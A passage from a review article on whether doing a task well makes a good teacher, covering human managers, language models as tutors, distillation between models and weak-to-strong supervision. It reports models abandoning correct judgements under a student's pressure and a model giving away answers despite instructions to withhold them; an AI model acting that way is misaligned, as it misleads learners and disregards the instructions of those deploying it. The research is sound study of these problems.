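| Sales | Sales compared with the rest of the firm | Change in subordinates' sales | Firms promoted them, partly for selling | Better sellers managed slightly worse |
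| Basketball | Playing career | Games and playoff rounds won | Teams hired them | Former players, especially all-stars, won more |
| Ordinary jobs | Competence at the worker's job | Workers' job satisfaction | Employers appointed them | Competent bosses had happier workers |
| Universities | Mostly publications | Mostly students' ratings | Universities hired them | Almost no relationship |

The most obvious difference is between the tasks. A Word Scramble adviser writes one note to a stranger, whereas a basketball coach works with the same players for months and can correct them as they play. Goodall and colleagues cite a study of Pat Summitt, a celebrated college coach, in which 48% of 3,296 recorded actions were instruction. A coach also chooses the line-up and the tactics. These are decisions about what to do, and Levari and colleagues accept that top performers may give useful advice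 on that kind of decision. Sales managers coach too, but they also set quotas, assign territories and handle administration, and a talent for closing deals may not help much with those.

The studies also measure success differently. A team's wins reflect everything a coach contributes, including things unrelated to teaching. Goodall and colleagues suggest that highly paid players may listen more readily to a former star, and that a famous coach may attract better players. Neither effect would show that former stars explain the game well. Value added in the sales study comes closer to measuring what a manager does for each subordinate, but it leaves out other contributions, such as choosing new products to sell.

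The findings may conflict largely because the studies compare different ranges of ability. Benson and colleagues examined the earlier sales of managers who had all worked in sales, so their results compare better and worse sellers and can't show how someone who had never sold anything would manage. Artz and colleagues asked whether the boss could do the work at all. Supervisors may need to know the job but gain little from being outstanding at it.

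Goodall disagrees, and says in the podcast that the most outstanding players became the best coaches. In the basketball results, the number of times a coach had been an all-star was the most consistent predictor of success. But coaches who had played without becoming all-stars did at least as well in the playoffs, reaching an average of 1.14 rounds, compared with 1.06 for the all-stars and 0.71 for those who had never played. The evidence is therefore stronger that coaches benefit from having played at the top level than from having been stars.

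Sales figures may also be a poor measure of skill. Within the same firm and month, a salesperson at the 75th percentile brought in about 11 times as much as one at the 25th. Some of that difference must come from the territory, products or clients that the firm assigned. Firms may therefore have been partly promoting people who had been given good territories, which would make the study weaker evidence about skill than about sales.

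Selection could explain part of the negative result in sales and the near-zero result in universities, but not the result in the word game, where the researchers decided at random who received whose advice. However, that experiment tested only a few written tips. A company could test management more fairly by choosing managers at random from candidates it considers about equally suitable, some of them strong sellers and some not, and then comparing their teams' results.

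## Models that solve problems as tutors of people

Language models became tutors much as salespeople become managers. Developers trained them to answer questions well, and students began using them for coursework. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys that put the share of British undergraduates using AI tools at 66% in 2024 and 95% in 2026.

### What a tutor does that a solver need not

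Suppose a student writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A solver only has to produce 5/6, but a tutor has to work out what the student believes. The student may have a rule of adding the tops and adding the bottoms, or may be thinking of test marks, where one out of two and one out of three do make two out of five. The tutor also has to withhold the answer and choose a question that exposes the mistake, such as whether 2/5 is more or less than 1/2. This takes pedagogical content knowledge as well as arithmetic.

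### Solving and teaching on MathTutorBench

MathTutorBench, the source of the croissant problem, has seven tasks. Two test mathematics by having the model solve word problems and break a correct solution into guiding questions. Three test whether it understands a student's work. It has to judge whether a solution is right, find the first wrong step in a solution, and reach the right answer after reading a conversation in which the student proposed a wrong one. In the other two, the model writes the teacher's next reply, given either the short prompt or the longer one from the croissant example.

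A reward model scores the replies. Macina and colleagues trained it on pairs of replies, one better than the other. The better reply might ask a guiding question or probe the student's understanding, while the worse one gave away part of the solution or met fewer of the researchers' teaching criteria. A model's win rate is the share of its replies that score higher than a human teacher's reply to the same student.

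| Model | Problems solved | Win rate, short prompt | Win rate, longer prompt | Win rate in longer conversations, short prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 64% | 63% | 45% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 61% | 67% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91% | 63% | 70% | 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% | 50% | 82% | 46% |
| LearnLM 1.5 Pro | 94% | 64% | 68% | 66% |
| ScienceTutor 7B | 62% | 37% | 48% | 38% |
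| SocraticLM 7B | 73% | 39% | 39% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 88% | 6% | 7% | 5% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained for mathematics, solved 88% of the problems but had a win rate of 6%. Llama 3.2 3B, a small general model, solved 60% but had a win rate of 64%. Macina and colleagues conclude that subject expertise and teaching ability appear to trade off against each other.

In the table as a whole, better solving seems to have neither helped nor harmed the models' teaching. Across the eight models, the correlation between problems solved and win rate with the short prompt is close to zero (−0.06), or about 0.3 without Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Among the three Llama models, the share of problems solved rises from 60% to 91% while the win rate stays between 61% and 64%. LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini trained for teaching, solved the most problems, tied for the highest win rate with the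 short prompt, and had by far the highest win rate in longer conversations.

SocraticLM is better evidence of a trade-off, because it is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained further on tutoring conversations. That training raised the win rate from 6% to 39% but lowered the share of problems solved from 88% to 73%. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two models on the same set of word problems and found a smaller drop, from 89% to 84%. Some of the 15-point drop may therefore come from how the benchmark prompts the models.

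### Results from 2026

These models are now old, but newer ones differ just as much. *OmniEdu* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models on Chinese college-entrance questions and three tutoring benchmarks. The benchmarks include TutorBench, which covers explanations, feedback and hints, and LongTutor, which tests whether a tutor can use a student's learning history.

| Model | Exam questions | MathTutorBench win rate | TutorBench | LongTutor teaching score |
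|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.2% | 87.9% | 54.0% | 2.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.0% | 10.5% | 51.0% | 1.89 |
| Kimi K3 | 94.9% | 20.0% | 63.7% | 2.17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.4% | 6.3% | 46.3% | 1.62 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.8% | 77.9% | 38.6% | 2.66 |

All five models did well on the exam questions, yet their win rates ranged from 6% to 88%, so solving ability can't explain the difference. The tutoring benchmarks also rank the models differently. GLM-5.3 had the second-highest win rate on MathTutorBench but the lowest score on TutorBench, where Kimi K3 did best. GPT-5.4's 6% win rate therefore doesn't prove that it is a poor tutor. It may write fuller explanations, which score worse on one benchmark and better on another.

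*From Solver to Tutor* (2026) found a similar split in slightly older models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 91.2 on problems that ran over several turns of conversation and 96.7 on correcting errors, but the tested models followed teaching principles inconsistently.

A tutor must also stand by a correct judgement when a student doubts it. Apostolakis and colleagues tested this on 13 recent models with 200 problems about trusses, frameworks of straight bars that support many bridges and roofs. The student presented a correct solution but insisted it was wrong, saying that friends, the professor and the answer key all had a different result.

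Gemini 4 Argon rejected the correct solution on only 1.6% of the problems it had solved itself, compared with 25.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 50% for GLM-5.3-Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol was the second-best solver, at 95.5%, but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. GPT-5.6 Luna solved only 64.5% of the problems but confirmed a similar share, 76%. The researchers didn't also ask about the same solutions in neutral words, so some rejections may reflect general strictness. Disagreement from a professor and an answer key is also a fairly good reason for doubt. Even so, a student who asks such a question needs a tutor who will check the work and defend it if it is correct.

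### Does a tutor need to be able to solve the problem?

*Is your multimodal large language model a good science tutor?* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2025) concludes that solving ability is necessary but not sufficient for good tutoring. Ten models wrote short tutorials on illustrated school science questions. GPT-4o played the student and rated each tutorial from 1 to 5 for qualities such as clarity, the order of the steps and whether it encouraged reasoning. CogVLM2 answered 97% of the questions correctly but averaged 2.30 as a tutor, while GPT-4o answered 87% correctly and averaged 4.88.

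This is weak evidence for either half of the conclusion. GPT-4o gave the highest score to its own tutorials, and models can favour work like their own. Liu and colleagues also suspect that some models had seen the test questions in training, in which case CogVLM2 may not be a strong solver. The claim that solving is necessary rests on a loose tendency for better solvers to get higher ratings.

Llama 3.2 3B seems to be a counterexample to the idea that a tutor must be good at solving the problems it teaches. Its replies usually beat the human teacher's, even though it failed 40% of the problems. However, a reward model that favours guiding questions may give a high score to a question from a tutor that has misunderstood the problem. A tutor surely needs the right answer, but someone else can supply it, just as a reference answer helps a weak judge.

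### Helping a student without giving away the answer

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured separately how much a tutor helps and how often it gives away the solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to tutor a simulated student, played by Llama 3.1 8B, on mathematics problems that the student model often got wrong. After each conversation, the student tried the problem several times, and another model judged whether the tutor had leaked the answer or taught badly in other ways. The reward was

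s if the judge accepted the conversation, and s − λ if it did not,

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were right and λ is a penalty that the researchers chose. If λ is 0.75, a tutor that gives away the answer and gets every attempt right earns 0.25. An acceptable hint that gets half the attempts right earns 0.5.

The next table shows results on 500 new problems. The last column is an average score from MathTutorBench's reward model, which was not used in the training.

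| Tutor | Rise in student's success (percentage points) | Conversations that gave away the solution | Teaching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 11.3 | 29.3% | −0.2 |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% | −2.8 |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% | 3.9 |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% | 1.5 |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% | 6.8 |

Without a penalty for giving away the solution, the tutor learned to do so in nine out of ten conversations. With a strong penalty, it rarely did, and the student still improved almost twice as much as with the untrained tutor.

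LearnLM had the highest teaching score, but its student barely improved. The researchers suggest that it may be too reluctant to tell students anything directly. A high MathTutorBench score therefore may not mean good teaching, since a tutor can get one by asking well-phrased questions that leave the student stuck. But the student was a language model, which may respond to hints quite differently from a child, and the test measured only whether it could solve the same problem straight after the conversation.

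The training also shows that a model can learn to teach better without losing much of its ability to solve problems. With a penalty of 1.25, its win rate on MathTutorBench rose from 37% to 57%, while the share of problems it solved fell from 87% to 83%. A version trained to imitate conversations the judge had accepted reached a higher win rate, 64%, but solved only 77%. Liang and colleagues avoided the loss by mixing tutoring examples with ordinary schoolwork. Their smallest model's win rate rose from 20% to 76%, and its exam score rose from 89.0% to 90.5%. Their training data drew on three of the collections used to build MathTutorBench, though they removed examples that overlapped with the test.

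### A habit of answering, or an inability to teach?

A model may give away answers because it can't do anything else, or because training has made that its default. Changing the prompt is a simple way to tell which. GPT-4o mini's win rate rose from 50% to 82% with the longer prompt, so it could already write much better replies than it normally did. The same prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's win rate by only one percentage point. That result is harder to interpret, because a model that follows instructions badly will fail this test whether or not it could teach.

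Some models keep giving away answers even when told not to. *CSTutorBench* (2026) tested small models as tutors for children's block-based programming, where students build programs by snapping commands together. One of OpenAI's open models, gpt-oss, kept completing students' next steps although its prompt told it to withhold answers. The paper calls this a "helpfulness compulsion" and suggests that it comes from training models to resolve users' problems as directly as possible. It did not test that explanation, but the tutor trained with no penalty makes it plausible, because rewarding that tutor only for the student's success tripled how often it gave away the solution.

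Working out what a student has misunderstood looks more like an ability that some models lack. The training that taught Qwen2.5-7B to ask questions and raised its win rate to 57% did not improve its score at finding the first wrong step, which fell from 0.39 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reading a student's wrong attempt can also make a model worse at solving the problem. Llama 3.1 70B solved 91% of problems by itself but reached the right answer only 19% of the time after reading a student's wrong one, although some of its replies may have continued the lesson without stating a final number.

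Recent models find clear errors much more reliably. On the truss problems, all 13 models caught at least 90% of the planted errors and identified the step that was wrong, though the error was nearly always in the first or second step. Judging what a student knows is still hard for models. On LongTutor, which asks them to judge this from the student's earlier work, the best model in Liang and colleagues' comparison was right only 54% of the time.

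### Comparisons with human tutors

How good the models look depends on which human tutors they are compared with. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) analysed 2,444 replies to students' mistakes in 296 conversations. The replies came from expert tutors, novice tutors and seven models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. People had rated each reply on whether it identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and made clear what the student should do next.

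The experts' replies scored above average and the novices' well below. The better models came close to the experts, while Phi-3, a small model, did about as badly as the novices. But Mistral 7B, also small, was one of the three models that did well on all four ratings. GPT-4 diagnosed mistakes well but was weaker at telling students what to do next, where the experts had their biggest advantage.

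The models generally pressed students less than the experts did to check their answers or explain their reasoning, though replies that pressed students in this way were rated higher. The models' replies were also longer and more polite. Length made no clear difference to the ratings, but more polite replies were rated slightly lower. A polite reply such as "That is a good try" does not help the student solve the problem.

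These ratings apply to single replies, and nobody measured what the students did next. A question can look like good teaching and still confuse the student. *ELBench* (2026) argues more generally that marking a transcript against a list of criteria measures the form of a teaching move and not its effect on the learner.

### Do students learn more?

Few studies have measured learning directly. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 88 studies of tutoring with language models. Seventy-seven evaluated the quality of the teaching, but only ten measured what people learned, and only one of those tested whether they remembered it later or could apply it to new material. Many of the other 78 had different aims, such as building simulated students, so not measuring learning wasn't necessarily a flaw.

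The most encouraging of the ten is a randomised trial by Greg Kestin and colleagues in an introductory university physics course. They compared an AI tutor with active learning in class, a demanding alternative in which students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. According to Apostolakis and colleagues, the AI tutor roughly doubled students' learning gains.

Apostolakis and colleagues also describe a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on practice problems but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. A version with teaching safeguards largely removed this harm. Unrestricted help from a model can therefore help students finish their work while leaving them less able to do it alone.

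The safeguards in both trials withheld answers from students, but they also supplied the tutor with verified solutions, which would have reduced its mistakes. The results therefore don't show how much of the benefit came from better teaching and how much from better answers.

The other trials in the review gave mixed results. Zachary Pardos and Shreya Bhandari found that students learned as much mathematics from help written by ChatGPT as from help written by human tutors. Ruffle&Riley, a system in which students talk with two AI characters, held students' attention better than reading did, but they did not learn significantly more in the short term. Choosing suitable exercises may matter as well as explaining them. In a five-month trial in high schools, Angel Chung and colleagues paired an AI tutor with software that adapted the order and difficulty of the practice problems. Students whose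 problems were adapted did better on an unassisted final exam than those who followed a fixed order.

A capable tutor is also of little use to students who don't engage with it. Philip Oreopoulos and Nina Low studied Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in a two-year school experiment. Adak and colleagues report that long-term access did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations.

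## Strong and weak models as teachers of other models

Teaching is much easier to measure when the student is also a model, because researchers can train identical copies of the student with different teachers and test each copy. Developers care about the results because they often train a small, cheap student model to imitate the outputs of a large teacher model, which is called distillation. If skill at a task always made a model better at teaching it, developers could pick the model that does the task best as the teacher.

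### What a teacher's probabilities add

In ordinary pre-training, a model predicts each token of a text. If it gives probability p to the token that comes next, its loss for that token is −ln p, and training reduces the average loss. Suppose the text is "The cat chased the mouse" and the only possible last words are "mouse", "rat" and "piano". The table gives invented probabilities for each.

| | mouse | rat | piano | Ordinary loss | Distillation loss |
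|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 70% | 25% | 5% | | |
| Student A | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Student B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.69 | 0.36 |

The ordinary loss is the same for both students because it depends only on the probability of "mouse". But Student B gives "piano" four times the probability of "rat", which is a worse mistake than any of Student A's. The distillation loss counts this mistake because it adds up q × ln(q/p) over the whole vocabulary, where q is the teacher's probability for a word and p is the student's. It is zero when the two match exactly. Other sentences about cats would eventually correct Student B too, but the teacher supplies this information at every word of the training text.

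Researchers usually mix the two losses:

loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × distillation loss.

The weight α controls how much of the student's training signal comes from the teacher, ranging from none at α = 0 to all of it at α = 1. At α = 0.5, the mixed loss is 0.39 for Student A and 0.53 for Student B.

### Twenty-four teachers and one student

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) trained 24 teachers and compared how much each helped the same student. The teachers came in four sizes, from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters, with six versions of each size trained on between 10 and 300 billion tokens of text. The student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens. As a baseline, a copy of the student trained on the same text in the same order without a teacher. For each teacher, they tried six values of α between 0.2 and 1 and reported the best result.

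The table shows the percentage change in the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with the copy without a teacher. That copy scored about 40%, so a relative gain of 4.3% is less than two percentage points.

| Teacher's training text (tokens) | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
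| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

Stronger teachers generally helped more, but only up to a point. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one that was the same size as the student raised the student's accuracy by 4.3%, while the largest raised it by only 2.8%. The largest teacher itself scored higher on the benchmarks, at 46.6% compared with 43.2%. It taught better after 30 billion tokens of training, when it scored 42.7%, than after 300 billion.

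This reversal depends on the measure used. When the researchers tested how well the student predicted text from 11 sources outside its training collection, the three larger teachers ranked in the same order as for accuracy, but their gains were close together, at 7.6%, 7.4% and 7.2%. On text from the training collection, the largest teacher helped more than the one the same size as the student (4.0% compared with 3.3%). So there is better evidence that the benefit levels off with very strong teachers than that they do worse than weaker ones.

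Lu and Liu's most striking example of a weak teacher had 0.7 billion parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. It was smaller than the student and had less training, but it raised the student's accuracy by a relative 1.3%, or about half a percentage point. It also made the student slightly worse at predicting text, and choosing the best of six settings makes small gains look larger than they are. The small teacher trained on 50 billion tokens is a more convincing case because it improved both accuracy (by 0.7%) and predictions of text from other sources (by 1.6%). A teacher with the same size and amount of training as the student also helped a little.

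Weak teachers worked best with α at or near 0.2, so the student still learned mostly from real text. For stronger teachers, the best α was usually between 0.6 and 1. Some teachers were too weak to help. When Lu and Liu trained every model on 50 billion tokens, the smallest teacher did not improve the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter student.

### Does anything matter besides the teacher's own loss?

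Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict this. The researchers, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

loss = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c.

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs. A teacher can therefore reach the same loss by being large or by training for longer. Busbridge and colleagues found that teachers with the same loss had the same effect on the student, whichever way they had reached it.

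Busbridge and colleagues also observed a "capacity gap". As the teacher improved, the student improved at first, then stopped improving and eventually got worse. The difference between the two models' probabilities kept growing, which suggests that the teacher was becoming harder for the student to imitate. The researchers conclude that the gap is in the ability to learn, which depends on training as well as size.

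The two studies agree more than they seem to. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well students predicted text of the kind they had trained on. On that measure, Lu and Liu also found that the teacher's loss predicted the student's gain regardless of the teacher's size, as long as α was high. The teacher's size and training mattered separately from its loss only for benchmark accuracy and for predictions of other kinds of text, neither of which is covered by Busbridge and colleagues' formula.

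According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation also has no advantage when a student has enough data and computing power, because the student can then reach as low a loss without a teacher. With less data and computing power, distillation is more efficient, but only if the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

The capacity gap also appears in models that process images. Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, distilled five such models into four smaller ones and tested the students as part of systems that answer questions about pictures. Stronger teachers helped in a few cases, but there was no consistent trend.

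### Learning from written answers

Developers often can't use a teacher's probabilities, because many commercial models don't provide them and different models may split text into different tokens. Instead, they train the student on answers the teacher has written.

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, compared 20 models as teachers. Each teacher answered the same 100,000 requests, and the researchers trained five small models on each teacher's answers. GPT models judged how often the students' replies to new requests were better than GPT-4's.

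Larger teachers were often worse than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters taught nearly every student better than the 27-billion version, and the 70-billion version of Llama 3.1 taught better than the 405-billion version. But small teachers were not better in general, since Qwen2.5-72B was one of the two best overall.

GPT-4 was the worst of seven teachers in a separate comparison. The student taught by GPT-4 had an average win rate of 5.7%, compared with 16.2% for the one taught by Qwen2.5-72B. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges disliked GPT-4's short answers. Length may not be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 also came last when the score was adjusted for length.

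The researchers attribute the pattern to compatibility between teacher and student. Students tended to learn well from teachers in their own family, and Gemma 2 2B learned best from a version of itself that had already been through post-training. They propose choosing teachers by

r / (1 + βL),

where r is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, L is the student's average loss on those answers before training, and β is 3. Suppose one teacher's answers score 10 with a loss of 1, and another's score 12 with a loss of 1.5. The formula gives the first teacher 2.5 and the second about 2.2, so it favours the teacher with the lower reward.

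Averaged over the five students, the formula's ranking of teachers had a correlation of 0.89 with their real ranking. The same reward model's scores alone reached 0.87, so allowing for compatibility improved the predictions only slightly. The quality of a teacher's answers was already a good guide to how well it taught, but that quality is different from the teacher's size or its skill at solving problems.

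### Can small models learn from strong reasoners?

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports similar comparisons in mathematics. The researchers trained ten student models on solutions to problems from a set of 7,500. In one comparison, the teacher was either QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length and often reconsiders its steps, or Qwen2.5-32B, which writes short solutions. In the other, it was either Qwen2.5-72B or Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the average scores of the six Qwen2.5 students on five mathematics benchmarks.

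| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14B | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters learned more from short solutions, and larger ones learned more from long solutions. The same pattern held among the four Llama students. The evidence about the teacher's size is weaker, because only three of the ten students did better with the small teacher, and for one of them the difference was less than a point.

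The table leaves out how well the students did before training on the teachers' solutions. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase repeated the experiment with the Qwen2.5 students and added those scores in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026). In most cases the training had made the student worse, so the original comparison largely showed which teacher harmed the students less.

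Kajitsuka and colleagues had two other objections to using Li and colleagues' experiment as a guide for developers. The experiment kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed the extra examples that a stronger teacher can provide. It also included students larger than their teachers, although distillation is usually meant to produce a smaller model. Both choices make sense for testing whether the capacity gap exists, but they make the results less useful for choosing a teacher.

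The new study used 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were much better than the students. Distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, and on 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. Signs of a capacity gap appeared in eight of the 11 but only two of the 10. The researchers conclude that the gap doesn't consistently dominate. That is fair for long reasoning, but it understates how often the gap appeared with large teachers. Most of the results come from single training runs, with only about 100 test questions per task.

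On the two tasks where one teacher was much better than the other, the better teacher's students did at least as well as the other's. This was mostly because the better teacher had solved more problems and so supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. When both teachers supplied the same number, most of the advantage disappeared, so the better teacher's explanations seem to have been no more useful.

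### Why a strong teacher can be hard to learn from

The first of three common explanations is that the student can't absorb what the teacher does. This is plausible for very small models, but size alone doesn't account for it. Li and colleagues found that long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics much less than a general model of the same size. A student may need some knowledge of the subject before it can benefit from advanced solutions.

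Style could matter as well. After students trained on long solutions or on solutions from a large teacher, their predictions changed most in how they ranked tokens such as "wait", "But" and "Let". A student may spend much of its training learning its teacher's style. This would also explain why students in Xu and colleagues' study learned well from teachers in their own model families.

A strong model may also leave out steps that a weaker one needs, much as an expert does with a novice. For example, it might go from 6x + 66 = 81.90 to x = 2.65 without showing the subtraction. Skipped steps could make a large teacher's solutions hard to follow, but they can't easily explain the trouble with long solutions, which tend to spell out more.

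Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that the best teacher may depend on how hard the problems are. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on either the easiest or the hardest fifth of a set of grade-school problems. Trained on the easy problems, the student scored 44.0% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher and 43.2% with a 7-billion-parameter one. Trained on the hard problems, it did slightly better with the larger teacher, scoring 42.4% rather than 42.0%.

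These differences are tiny. The researchers also measured the student's loss on each teacher's solutions. The strongest teacher's solutions were the easiest for the student to predict on hard problems, but slightly harder to predict than the others' on easy problems. So stronger teachers don't always write solutions that are harder to follow. Cao and colleagues report better results from starting with easy problems and a weak teacher, then moving to harder problems and stronger teachers.

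### Models trained to teach

All these teachers had learned to answer questions, and nobody had trained them to help a student. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, did so at the Japanese company Sakana AI. Their teacher, based on Qwen2.5-7B, receives a problem together with its solution and writes an explanation that connects the two. Its reward is

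u − λd.

The term u measures the probability the student assigns to the correct solution after reading the explanation. A teacher could score well on u by repeating the solution, so d, weighted by the constant λ, penalises explanations that are improbable to the student. It compares the teacher's probabilities for each token of the explanation with those of the student, which is given the problem but not the solution. Both terms give extra weight to the worst token, so one improbable step still counts heavily in a long explanation.

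The researchers trained new students on the explanations and compared them with students trained on solutions by DeepSeek R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. Another model had tidied up R1's solutions first. The table shows average scores on two mathematics benchmarks and one graduate-level science benchmark.

| Student and number of examples | Before training | After R1's solutions | After the 7B teacher's explanations |
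|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 1,000 examples | 39.2 | 42.4 | 47.4 |
| 7B, 17,000 examples | 39.2 | 46.6 | 49.5 |
| 32B, 1,000 examples | 53.2 | 65.6 | 71.4 |
| 32B, 17,000 examples | 53.2 | 71.5 | 73.2 |

The small teacher did better in every comparison, although its lead with 17,000 examples and the larger student is too small to mean much. One of the benchmarks, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single problem accounts for more than half of that lead. Even a tie would be remarkable, because Qwen2.5-7B, the model the teacher was built from, solved only 10% of the AIME problems, while the 32-billion-parameter student went from 27% to 67%.

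Cetin and colleagues also compared training a model to teach with training it to solve problems. They trained another copy of the 7-billion-parameter model by rewarding right answers, then used its solutions to teach. Every student, including those without a teacher, was then trained with reinforcement learning. Students that started from the solver's solutions ended with an average of 38.6%, below the 40.8% of students that had no teacher. The average was 43.9% when GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the solutions, and 50.5% when students started from the trained teacher's explanations.

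This is strong evidence that practice at solving problems can leave a model a poor teacher. It doesn't show how much of the difference came from the reward, because the trained teacher could see the correct solutions and the solver could not. Even before reinforcement learning, the teacher could write useful explanations. When the researchers had it write 16 explanations for each problem and kept the one with the highest reward, students gained 90% as much from these as from R1's solutions.

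The trained teacher's skill also carried over to a new task, which was to reach a target number by combining a given set of numbers with arithmetic. Without further training, it wrote explanations that taught students better than reinforcement learning on the task itself did. As before, the teacher was given the solutions, which a program had generated.

But giving a teacher extra information can harm the student's learning. *DOPD* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and learns from the teacher's probabilities for each token. When the teacher was given hints about the problem, the student improved faster at first but later got worse, and its answers became less varied. The researchers call this the "privilege illusion". A hint about which method will work can lead the teacher to give the first step a high probability, and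 the student learns to copy that probability without having the hint that justifies it.

They address this by identifying which of the teacher's corrections reflect greater ability. They give both models the hint and compare the probabilities each assigns to every token. Where the models still differ, the hint can't be the reason, so the student learns more from the teacher on those tokens. Across eight benchmarks, this beat ordinary on-policy distillation by an average of 7.5 points. Cetin and colleagues' penalty for surprising explanations addresses a similar problem by discouraging steps that make sense only to someone who knows the solution.

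### Weak teachers of stronger students

Weak-to-strong training means training a more capable model on labels or ratings from a less capable one. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) to study a problem people may one day face, supervising models much more capable than themselves. The researchers tested whether small models could supervise large ones.

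They trained a small model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave its best attainable score. The performance gap recovered is

(student's score − weak teacher's score) / (best attainable score − weak teacher's score).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 72% and the same student trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered is 12/20, or 60%. It is zero if the student only matches its teacher.

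A student model can do better than its teacher because it has already learned a great deal in pre-training, and the labels only have to indicate what the task is. The kind of mistakes the teacher makes also matters. If it gives wrong answers to a random 30% of sums, correct addition is still the simplest rule that fits most of its labels. But if it never carries, the student may learn to do the same. In early tests by Burns and colleagues, students generally improved more on their teachers when the teachers' errors were harder to imitate.

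The students were models from the GPT-4 family, and some took millions of times as much computation to pre-train as their teachers. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40% with some teachers close to them in strength, but nearly 0% with the weakest. The students did worst on the task closest to supervision, predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer, where they usually recovered only about 10%.

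Simple changes to the training helped on some tasks. On the language tasks, the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded the student for keeping its own predictions when they differed from the teacher's. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, this raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Training a series of models, each slightly larger than the one that taught it, helped on chess but made little difference on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

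Training for too long also hurt the students' performance, because they gradually learned their teachers' mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but the researchers could find that moment only by checking the students' answers against the correct labels. Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did.

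Burns and colleagues warn that their test may be easier than the real problem. The strong models were pre-trained on plenty of work by people who could do these tasks, but future models won't have seen superhuman performance in the same way. They may also be very good at predicting what a person would say, which would make it easy for them to copy human mistakes.

Later research has refined these findings, but the main limits remain. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image task, the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher became weaker relative to the student. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error that depend mainly on the quality of the weak teacher and on what the training rewards. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the student beats its teacher by at least as much as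 the two disagree. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the same three-model comparison as the usual procedure. AI agents have since used that comparison to search for better methods.

### Must the teacher be able to do the task?
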